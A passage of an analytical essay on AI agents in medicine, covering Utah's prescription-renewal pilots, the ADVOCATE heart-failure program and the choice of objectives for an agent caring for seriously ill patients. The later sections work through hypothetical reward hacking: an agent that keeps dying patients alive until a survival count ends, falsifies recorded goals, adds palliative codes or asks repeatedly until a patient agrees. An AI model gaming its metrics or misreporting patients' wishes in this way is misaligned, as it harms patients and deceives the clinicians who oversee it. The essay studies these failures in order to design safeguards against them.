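Utah's doctors have less power over the pilot. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day, in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that the state would try to address the board's concerns. The pilot continued with a physician still reviewing every refill, but only the first phase includes that safeguard. According to Perrone, five AI specialists, none of them doctors, were overseeing the pilot in July. The licensing board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the state office,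 and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list.

Responsibility for a mistake is harder to determine. Utah requires a licensed physician's name on every refill, but the physician can approve it "through the protocol" that doctors set for the software, so the named doctor may never have seen the request. The *JAMA Internal Medicine* researchers say responsibility could be divided among the developer, a doctor who reviewed an earlier batch, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

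In May, the state office found that those terms denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It wanted the malpractice waiver removed and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. Its published rules now prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and require them to carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or to insure themselves. But at the end of August, the researchers reported terms that still denied a doctor–patient relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration. An injured patient keeps her right to sue, but she might have to challenge the terms of service before anyone considers the medical error.

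### From acne to heart failure

Utah has approved other systems with narrower tasks. In October 2026, the state added three pilots, which cover first prescriptions for acne, refills, and plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review, according to Vaidya (*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). Two large hospital systems have also agreed to test AI tools and report back to the state (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

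The most ambitious project is ADVOCATE, a program announced in January 2026 by ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds health research. It aims to build agents for people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. The agents would connect to patients' records, help book appointments, give advice on diet, write and change prescriptions, and recommend when a human should step in. ARPA-H has since chosen teams and committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the four-year, $62.7 million program, according to its award announcement.

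| System | Task | Main limits | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews drugs for long-term conditions | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances | Physicians, before each renewal at first and later afterward |
| Legion Health | Renews psychiatric maintenance drugs | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances | Physicians, before each renewal at first |
| August AI | Renews existing prescriptions | No new drugs, dose changes or controlled substances | Physicians, before each renewal at first |
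| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes treatments for the skin | Adults only; no pills; no severe cases or pregnant patients | Two physicians for every prescription at first |
| Expect Fitness | Screens symptoms and provides pelvic floor exercises | Conservative physical therapy only | Humans at first, with less review later |
| ADVOCATE agents (in development) | Would adjust heart drugs, support diagnosis and book appointments | Would need authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Clinicians and a second AI system |

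ADVOCATE has no patient results yet. It is the program most likely to bring an agent into end-of-life care, although nobody describes it that way. ARPA-H's *Use of AI tools in ADVOCATE proposal reviews* includes older adults with advanced heart disease who live at home among the intended patients. More than a quarter of the patients in the Yale heart failure trial died within a year of entering the hospital, so an agent caring for similar people would have many dying patients.

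Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that an agent should be able to do what a cardiologist could do over the phone. For a man with advanced heart failure who is short of breath at night, that could mean raising his diuretic dose, calling an ambulance or calling his hospice nurse. Each decision is ordinary, but a series of them could determine whether he dies at home or in intensive care. ARPA-H's published list of tasks doesn't include asking patients about their goals or referring them to palliative care. The teams may add both, and they would need to, because an agent that can only adjust treatment and call for help could overuse those options, as the system that had no treatment to choose but ventilators overused them.

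ADVOCATE will also develop a "supervisory agent" to monitor the other agents after clinics start using them, according to the ARPA-H program page. Software can review every conversation, which no team of doctors could do. But if the supervisor works from the same incomplete records, it will miss the same changes in a patient's wishes. It would be most useful with separate information, such as the patient's own answers about whether the agent had understood her.

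### What regulators require

The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, exempts some advisory software from FDA regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't fit agents that prescribe by themselves or advise patients directly, because no professional reviews their decisions or advice first. Even so, the FDA has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). ADVOCATE, by contrast, aims to get formal FDA authorization in about three years.

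Utah sets its own requirements in contracts with each company, and they are strictest for new prescriptions. Two independent physicians must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions before a pharmacy receives it. The company can apply to move to weekly reviews of prescriptions already sent once it meets two conditions. Doctors must have agreed with at least 95% of the software's decisions over hundreds of cases, and the software must never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that forces it to hand over to a human. Later, monthly audits must cover at least 10% of cases. The company must report any severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every case.

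Doctronic's early 91% agreement with doctors would have failed the 95% test. The standard is still fairly weak where some errors are more serious than others, because a system could agree with doctors 95% of the time and make its worst mistakes in the other 5%. Utah's ban on missed hard stops helps only with dangers that somebody anticipated and wrote a rule for, such as pregnancy.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also requires agreements under which a company gains nothing by sending fewer cases to humans. This principle is good but hard to enforce, because a physician's time costs money and a Doctronic patient pays only $4.

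Utah has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of the pilots. The office is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. By that standard, decisions about life support should be among the last that a state delegates to software, and none of the pilots covers end-of-life care. But the office applies the standard to tasks, and a low-risk task can still involve a dying patient. Software that works mainly from a dispensing record depends on the patient to report that she is no longer stable.

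### Predicting what a patient would want

A patient who is unconscious or has severe dementia can't answer questions, so doctors usually ask a relative what she would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time.

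In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed training a language model further on a patient's own writing and records, so that it could estimate what she would choose when she can't decide for herself. They did not test a working system.

To test such a model, researchers would have to ask people about their wishes while they can still answer, keep the answers from the model and compare its predictions with them. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure. Suppose 70 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 30 would want one. Here are two invented predictors with the same accuracy:

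| Predictor | Correct predictions | Patients denied a ventilator they wanted | Patients given a ventilator they would have refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts refusal | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Is right for 70% of each group | 70 | 9 | 21 |

Both do slightly better than the surrogates in the 2006 review, but the first learned nothing about any individual and would let all 30 patients who wanted a ventilator die without one. Choosing between them requires weighing the two kinds of error, as does setting a threshold for a mortality model.

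A model's training data may also be out of date. Someone may have written at 50 that she would never want to live with a disability, then adapted to one at 70 and valued her life. A model trained on decades of her emails could reproduce her earlier view instead of her current one. Her daughter may predict her wishes less accurately on average but know what she said last month. There is also a moral reason to involve the daughter, since many patients want their families to decide, even if their families might get some answers wrong.

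With a do-not-resuscitate order, the patient or someone acting for her has already made the decision. An agent needs to find the order, check that it is current and follow it, without having to predict anything. A chatbot that works from a dispensing record would probably never have access to the order. Developers could test agents by placing orders in different parts of simulated records, including some that the patient has since revoked, and counting how often the agent acts against a current order or follows a revoked one.

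Tests of survival estimates can't replace tests of this kind. When oncologists in the lung cancer experiment saw a correct prediction, their estimates improved but their recommendations hardly changed. A language model could also estimate survival well and still recommend the same treatment to everybody. A more informative experiment would give the model two cases that are identical except that one patient wants every chance of living longer and the other wants to stay at home. The same advice for both would show that the model's recommendations don't take the patients' wishes into account.

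### Asking at any hour

Agents could most help patients who can still speak for themselves. Even with the Pennsylvania prompts, fewer than a third of the patients who died had a recorded conversation about their wishes, largely because oncologists had little time. An agent could talk with a patient for an hour on a Sunday night and continue the following week. Users of Doctronic have praised its availability and its support for several languages, though the state has only anecdotal evidence of this.

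Agents could help a great deal by speaking with patients in their own language. One doctor in Tennessee stopped a palliative care referral and noted that the patient spoke no English. An agent could have asked the patient about the referral in his language. Agents could at first be required to leave prognosis to the oncologist, as Stanford's care coaches were.

Making an agent available to patients may not achieve much by itself. In the second Pennsylvania trial, the survey sent to patients before their visit had no effect on its own. A conversation with an agent could go much deeper than the survey's three questions, but someone would still have to read the result and change the patient's care.

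Persuasion is a more serious worry. Patients' answers depend on how a nurse describes palliative care, and nurses describe it in different ways. An agent might use the same wording with 10,000 people. If a slight slant in that wording led 5% of them to refuse treatment they would otherwise have accepted, it would change the decisions of 500 people, though no single conversation would look improper. A developer paid by a hospital or an insurer could have a financial interest in the direction of the slant.

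Agents can also make a patient's wishes look more settled than they are. For example, a frightened patient might say at night that she can't take any more, and the agent might write that she prefers comfort care. Even human readers often disagree about the goals expressed in a recorded discussion, so no summary should be recorded as her decision. It would be safer to record her own words and have a clinician confirm them with her during the day.

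If nobody does, the unclear responsibility in Utah becomes much more troubling. A patient who dies after software misrecorded her wishes can't notice the error and complain, as she might with a wrong refill, and her family may never learn that software wrote the note.

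## Choosing an objective for an agent that works with seriously ill patients

Software can misrecord a dying patient's wishes by accident, but an agent could also learn to write false notes if doing so raised its score. Its owners' choice of what to score therefore matters a great deal.

A hypothetical hospital makes an agent responsible for 1,000 seriously ill patients. The agent can message them, propose referrals and draft orders for a clinician to sign. Under ordinary care, 800 of the patients would be alive after 90 days, 250 would return to the hospital, and staff would record 300 conversations about goals. Reviewers could tell whether care matched the patient's goals in 690 cases, and it did in 500 of those. For each of these figures, the agent would have an easy way to improve it without helping anyone.

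| Objective | Ordinary care | A cheap way to do better | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day survival | 800 alive | Draft orders that keep 30 dying patients on life support until day 91 | 830 alive |
| Recorded conversations | 300 | Hold ten short exchanges with each of the 100 patients who reply fastest | 1,300 |
| Fewer readmissions or lower cost | 250 readmitted | Advise 50 breathless patients to wait and see how they feel tomorrow | 200 readmitted |
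| Goal-concordant care (care that matches what patients want) | 500 of 690 (72%) | Change the recorded goals of the 190 mismatched patients to "unclear" | 500 of 500 (100%) |

An agent that tries many approaches and keeps whichever raise its score could arrive at any of these without planning to deceive anyone. People working under similar targets have done some of the same things.

### Keeping patients alive until the count ends

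Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey gave 38 patients new hearts in 2018, and six of them died within a year. Its one-year survival rate of 84.2% was well below the national rate of 91.5%, ProPublica reported, and federal regulators sometimes penalize programs with low rates. With so few patients, one more death would have lowered the rate by another 2.6 percentage points.

One of the patients, Darryl Young, suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. ProPublica found from recordings of staff meetings that the team was fixated on keeping him alive for the sake of the survival rate, rather than on his quality of life or his family's wishes. The program's director told staff not to discuss options such as hospice with the family until a year after the surgery. The team appeared to have tailored its decisions to the survival rate for at least four patients.

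An agent could delay hospice without giving anyone an instruction like that, by never proposing it before day 90. An auditor who read all its messages would find nothing wrong with any of them. A longer window doesn't solve the problem, since the window in Newark was a full year.

### Moving deaths out of the count

An agent scored on survival could also change which deaths count. Hospitals in England and Canada could do this under the hospital standardized mortality ratio, which divides a hospital's actual deaths by the number a statistical model predicts for similar patients, then multiplies by 100. A score above 100 means more deaths than predicted. The Canadian ratio leaves out patients whose main diagnosis is palliative care. The English ratio, produced by the analysts Dr Foster, included these patients but assigned them a higher risk of death.

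Suppose the model expects 200 deaths among the agent's 1,000 patients and 200 die, so the ratio is 100. The agent has a palliative code added to the records of 50 patients who will die, each with a predicted risk of 50%. The Canadian rule would remove 50 actual deaths and 25 expected ones, lowering the ratio to 86 (150 / 175). If the English model raised the same patients' predicted risk to 90%, expected deaths would rise to 220 and the ratio would fall to 91. The ratio could fall in either case even if all 50 codes were accurate and the patients' care didn't change.

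In England, the share of deaths with a palliative code rose from 3.3% in 2006 to 17.3% in 2012/13, according to Dr Foster figures in a press report that the blog post *It's Ok, Boss* (2014) reproduces. Brian Jarman, a founder of the Dr Foster Unit at Imperial College London, told a public inquiry that some hospital trusts were effectively "removing deaths". He suspected a "concerted effort" in one region, HSJ reported.

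Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox report in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010* that the inquiry made no formal finding about anyone's intentions. They add that the official definition of palliative care broadened in 2007 and narrowed again in 2010, and that coding rose after the first change and fell after the second.

Chong and colleagues studied 12.6 million discharges from Canadian hospitals. Between 2004–2006 and 2008–2010, when Canada began publishing hospital mortality ratios, the national ratio fell by 8.55 points while palliative coding rose sharply. When they included palliative patients in the calculation, using three methods, the ratio fell by at most 6.35 points and may have risen slightly. They estimate that coding accounted for at least a quarter of the apparent improvement.

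Gaming probably explains only part of the increase in palliative coding. The share of patients with a palliative code rose from 1.67% to 3.40% in hospitals with public scores, but it also rose from 1.78% to 3.18% in the other hospitals. New national coding guidelines issued in 2006 may explain most of the increase in both groups. On these raw figures, public scoring added about a third of a percentage point. Still, a mortality ratio that improves this much when staff follow new coding guidelines is a poor target, even for hospitals that don't game it.

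England has since changed its measures. Its official indicator does not adjust for palliative care, because trusts record it so differently (NHS Digital, *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators*, 2025). The indicator also counts deaths within 30 days of discharge, so a hospital can't improve its figure by sending dying patients home for their last week.

Telstra, which took over Dr Foster's ratio, found it harder to decide whether to adjust for palliative care codes. Its *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022) reports that the share of patients with a palliative code ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% across the country, partly because trusts with a palliative team on site were more likely to record one. But the model predicted deaths less well without the code, and trusts that really did care for many dying people would have looked worse, so Telstra recommended keeping it.

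Telstra Health UK later reversed itself. In an article it sponsored, the company announced a new ratio without the palliative code, after an outside reviewer it had commissioned advised that this would be fairer. This and several other changes moved nearly a third of trusts into a different performance band. The code helped predict deaths, but the company dropped it because hospitals recorded it so unevenly. A hospital might likewise have to stop scoring its agent on any information that the agent itself writes.

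### Paying for each patient on a pathway

England's experience with the Liverpool Care Pathway is a reason for caution about using a conversation count as the objective, even though such a count seems safer than a survival target because conversations rarely hurt anyone. The pathway involved much more than talking. It was a plan of care for people whom staff expected to die within two or three days, and was meant to bring hospice standards into hospitals.

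Local health authorities paid some trusts to use the pathway. Pickover (2012), in *85% of hospital trusts adopt controversial end-of-life care regime*, reports that 85% of the 72 trusts that gave figures to the *Daily Telegraph* used the pathway, and 62% of those had received or expected payments for meeting targets. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2013), the government made three reasonable points in its defense: experts around the world considered the pathway best practice, the payments existed to reward good practice, and the health department itself had set no targets.

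After alarming press reports, the government asked Julia Neuberger, a rabbi and member of the House of Lords, to lead an independent review of the Liverpool Care Pathway. *More Care, Less Pathway* (2013) concluded that patients could die peacefully and with dignity when well-trained teams used the pathway properly. Where care was already poor, staff sometimes used it as a "tick box exercise". Families described sudden, unexplained changes in treatment, heavy sedation, and patients being refused a drink. The panel also heard many reports of staff filling in the forms wrongly, including by recording observations that families believed nobody had made.

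The panel was firm that the payments were a risk, but it had little evidence of their effect and did not show that they had led to anyone being put on the pathway wrongly. It thought payments for each patient "may well have encouraged" box-ticking and had certainly fed fears that hospitals were hastening deaths for gain. It declined to judge financial incentives in the rest of the health service, but wanted these payments to stop. On July 15, 2013, the responsible minister asked for them to end immediately, according to Parallel Parliament (2013).

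US Medicare's payments for advance care planning show that a count of conversations can be a poor measure of their quality, even when nobody is cheating. Medicare began paying for these talks in 2016 and had spent more than $340 million on them by the end of 2019, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Providers Did Not Always Comply With Federal Requirements* (2022). Auditors examined 691 of these services in doctors' offices and found that 466 did not meet the billing rules, because, they said, providers did not understand the requirements. Many of those 466 talks may have been good, but Medicare could not tell from the claims.

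*Advance care planning and care coordination for people with parkinsonism*, a 2026 trial, used the share of participants with documented end-of-life preferences as its main outcome because similar programs had changed that measure before. This choice is sensible because a trial needs an outcome that the program can change. But that responsiveness is a warning sign in an agent's objective, since a measure that a good program can easily raise will probably be easy for a bad program to raise too.

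### Saving money and respecting wishes can look alike

Lower cost is the hardest of the four objectives to distinguish from good care. Hsu and Garner (2020) report in *Associations between the receipt of inpatient palliative care and acute care outcomes* that most Canadians would prefer to die at home or somewhere like it, but that end-of-life care in Canada still centers on hospitals. An agent that helped such patients stay at home would probably save money and do what they wanted. Stanford's program also began partly out of concern about the number of deaths in its hospitals.

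Some evidence suggests that an agent could learn to link palliative care with lower costs from billing data. *The association between varying levels of palliative care involvement on costs*, a study of final hospital stays in Canada, reports that Alberta had the highest average cost per day and the lowest level of inpatient palliative care. But Alberta also spends more on health care in general, and the study says the connection needs further analysis. An agent told to cut costs would have no reason to wait for that analysis before proposing palliative care to everyone.

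The cost-cutting agent fails patients who want another course of treatment. There may be many among the 1,000, since most respondents to the Pennsylvania survey were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. The agent would also fail the 50 breathless patients in the table. If a few of them died overnight, the readmission figure would improve further.

A cost objective would also damage trust in sound advice. A patient who learned that the agent scores higher when she declines treatment would have good reason to doubt even its honest advice about hospice. Families in England drew a similar inference from the Liverpool payments.

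### Why it is hard to score care against wishes

That leaves goal-concordant care, which many specialists regard as the best measure of care in serious illness, though they have not agreed on how to measure it. Chua, Berler and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Centered Measures of Goal Concordance in Geriatrics and Palliative Care*, reviewed 63 studies and found 44 different questionnaires and other measures that rely on reports from patients or caregivers.

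Medical notes are the main alternative, and the fourth row of the table is based on a study of them. In *Measuring Goal-Concordant Care Using Electronic Clinical Notes*, clinicians divided six months of care for 109 patients into 398 periods, starting a new one at each recorded discussion of goals. Care matched the goals in 50% of the periods and conflicted with them in 19%. In the other 32%, it was unclear whether care matched the goals.

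A score that leaves out the uncertain periods would be 73%, and the agent could raise it to 100% by recording every mismatched goal as unclear. A hospital could prevent this by counting uncertain periods as failures, but the agent would then score higher by recording a definite goal for every patient, including those who were undecided.

The timing of the measurement also matters, because an agent scored only at death could give patients care that doesn't match their goals for months and still score well. Of the 50 patients who died, 42 (84%) were receiving care that matched their goals at the time of death, but the typical patient had matching care in only 40% of the periods.

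*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies. In ten of them, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional time researchers asked. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because asking more often gives patients more chances to answer differently. But patients' health, mood and understanding of their prognosis also seemed to affect what they wanted.

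An agent that can choose when to ask could exploit day-to-day changes in what a patient wants. Suppose a patient wants to live as long as possible on 60% of days and wants comfort above all on the other 40%, and the agent has already drafted orders for comfort care. If it asks her on up to three separate days and stops as soon as she agrees, it has a 78% chance of recording her agreement (1 − 0.6³). Her record would be misleading even though every answer in it was truthful, because the agent stopped asking once she agreed.

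Medical records don't always include a patient's goals. In the study of medical notes, 26 of the 109 patients (24%) had no recorded discussion of their goals in the six months. Reviewers found it much easier to classify the care, agreeing 95% of the time, but they had to work out what each treatment was for. Doctors drained fluid from one patient's abdomen to relieve pain and from another's to find the cause of shock. A program that matched procedures to goals would treat the two as the same.

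Researchers can't survey patients who have died, and the relatives they can ask instead may not know the answers. In *Goal-Concordant Care After Severe Acute Brain Injury*, one family member per patient said what the patient would want and what kind of care the patient was getting, and the researchers counted the care as concordant if the two answers agreed. A daughter who has come to terms with a decision may describe her parent's wishes and care in the same way even if they differ.

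Studies of whether patients received the treatment they wanted need to include both those who died and those who survived. The question matters most for those who died, but some survivors also received treatment they had never wanted. The protocol for a German nursing home trial, *Effectiveness of a complex regional advance care planning intervention*, criticizes earlier studies for covering only people who had died, written wishes or hypothetical situations. Under the protocol, researchers will also check whether residents who survived a life-threatening crisis received the treatment they wanted.

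### Testing four safeguards

Since each objective has a shortcut to a high score, a hospital might try to limit what the agent can do to affect its score. One proposal is to give it only process tasks, such as finding old notes, booking appointments and reminding clinicians. A supervisor can check within a day whether an appointment exists but must wait three months for a 90-day survival figure.

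But staff can also carry out a process without thinking about the patient. The Independent Review of the Liverpool Care Pathway found that hospital staff often seemed to start a syringe driver, a pump that delivers drugs continuously, as the "next step" on the pathway, even for patients who were not in pain. Drafting an order is also more than a process task, because doctors would often let the agent's draft stand, as they did with about nine in ten automatic referrals in Tennessee and in the eleven-hospital trial. The hospital could restrict the agent to drafting orders that a clinician has requested.

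Making a patient's refusal final would stop the agent from trying one wording after another until she gave in. This protects her well if the agent's objective is survival, but badly if the objective is to reduce cost, because every refusal of treatment then raises the score. Her wishes may also change, so a refusal in March shouldn't rule out an offer in June. It would be better for a refusal to bind only the agent, which would drop the subject and tell a named clinician exactly what she had declined. The patient or the clinician could then raise it again.

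The agent should also apply her refusal only to what she refused. Many relatives told the Liverpool panel that staff had treated agreement not to attempt resuscitation as agreement to the whole pathway. Some patients can't refuse at all. The panel heard that drugs had made some people drowsy so quickly that they could no longer ask for a drink. It wanted every patient on the pathway who lacked the capacity to decide to have an independent advocate. An agent that treats an unanswered message as consent would do the most harm to these patients.

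Requiring doctors to give reasons for overriding the software can reveal facts it didn't have, as doctors' reasons did in Tennessee. But the requirement also makes it slightly harder to reject the software's recommendation than to let it stand. The Liverpool panel instead recommended that staff discuss a syringe driver with the patient or family as far as possible, and write down their reasoning, before starting one. That is the better rule for an agent that proposes serious steps. Whoever wants to start or stop a treatment should justify it, and anyone should be able to block the agent's proposal without giving a reason.

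Written reasons are weaker evidence when software produces them, because a language model can write a plausible paragraph for any order. The hospital could require each reason to cite something a clinician can check, such as a test result or a dated quote from the patient.

The last proposal is to keep whoever gains financially from setting the thresholds. This does little good if the party that benefits still decides which patients meet them. The Liverpool payments, which supporters of the proposal can cite, already had some separation, because local authorities set the targets and the trusts earned the money. But the trusts' own staff judged who was dying. Canada's coding guidelines also came from a national body, and each hospital applied them to its own patients.

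The separation therefore has to extend to the records. If a vendor's fee depends on the number of conversations, its agent shouldn't file the notes used to count them. This would be awkward, because saving clinicians from writing notes is one of the main reasons to buy such an agent. Removing the financial incentive would not be enough, since hospitals with high mortality ratios also feared for their reputations.

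For the agent with 1,000 patients, the written task might then include these rules:

- Each week, give a named clinician a list of patients with no discussion of goals on record, and offer those patients a time to talk to a person.
- Store what a patient says about her goals in her own words, with the date. Never sort it into a category or mark it as a decision.
- After a refusal, stop, report it and don't return to the subject unless the patient or the clinician does.
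- Draft an order only at a clinician's request, and cite the evidence for it.
- If a patient seems to want treatment stopped, tell the clinician on duty at once, but leave the decision to the senior clinician responsible for her.

The final rule follows the Liverpool panel, which wanted senior clinicians to make such decisions "in the cool light of day" unless the matter was urgent. None of the rules gives the agent a number to maximize. A language model could still follow them badly, for instance by making the talk sound so tedious that few patients accept.

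### Audit the proxies, avoid them, or accept some mistakes

Some people would keep measurable objectives and audit them, because hospitals can't improve what they never measure, and they can fix bad targets. Canada's mortality ratio was probably still falling after publication began, even with palliative patients included, and Chong and colleagues accept that publication may have led hospitals to adopt safer practices. England fixed its measures by counting deaths after discharge and dropping the palliative adjustment. Audits are also getting easier. Zaidi and colleagues describe how language models can now find and measure discussions of goals in medical notes. A hospital could check every conversation the agent recorded and have a nurse phone a random sample of the patients.

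The repairs took a long time, though. Palliative coding was climbing in England by 2007, and the company behind the ratio still recommended keeping the adjustment in December 2022. An agent that adjusts its behavior every week could find several new ways around a measure before anyone finished investigating the first. A language model that audits notes also depends on what the agent wrote in them. The most valuable part of the audit would be the phone calls to patients, which are no longer possible after a patient dies.

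Others would not give any outcome objective to agents that work with patients at the end of life. They can argue that the right outcome differs from patient to patient and sometimes from week to week, so any single score will be wrong for many patients. The mistakes are permanent, and the people who suffer them seldom live to report them. The panel that reviewed the Liverpool Care Pathway took a similar view of hospital incentives. It recommended ending payments tied to the pathway's use, even though it had no proof that they had changed which patients were put on it.

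This position requires a way to decide who is at the end of life. The panel complained that the phrase could mean anything from the last year to the last hours, and the Pennsylvania model missed many of the patients who died. If the hospital used a model like that to decide which patients to protect from agents with a survival or cost target, many dying patients would be left with such an agent. It would be simpler to withhold these targets from any agent that works with seriously ill people, including those who will live for years.

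One argument for accepting imperfect agents is that current care often goes badly. Doctors who don't know what a patient wants tend to provide all possible care, according to *Concordance of End-of-Life Care With End-of-Life Wishes*. At the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals, which have studied the problem for years, 39% of the patients in the study of medical notes had at least one period of care that conflicted with their goals. The Liverpool panel heard repeatedly about nights and weekends without enough staff or any access to a palliative team. An agent that makes some mistakes could still be better than no help at those times. Delay also harms patients, and the panel warned doctors not to respond to its criticisms by treating dying patients as though they could always be cured.

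The Liverpool pathway is also the best argument against moving quickly on those grounds. Hospitals adopted it because their care of dying people was poor, and it spread for nearly ten years without an independent prospective test. The BMJ's *Liverpool care pathway is scrapped* notes that the review made few direct criticisms of the pathway itself, apart from its name. The problems came from how people used it, and they were worst on wards that were already failing. An agent would seem most attractive on those same wards, where staff would have the least time to notice its mistakes.

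On this evidence, the hospital should keep all four measures but give none of them to the agent as an objective. Researchers could still track survival, readmissions, conversations and the match between care and patients' goals, and compare the results with those of similar patients who don't have the agent. This safeguard would weaken if the vendor adjusted the agent after every evaluation and kept whichever version scored best, because the evaluation would then become the objective. To guard against that, the hospital could withhold some measures from the vendor, such as phone interviews with patients and bereaved relatives, and change the questions from time to time.
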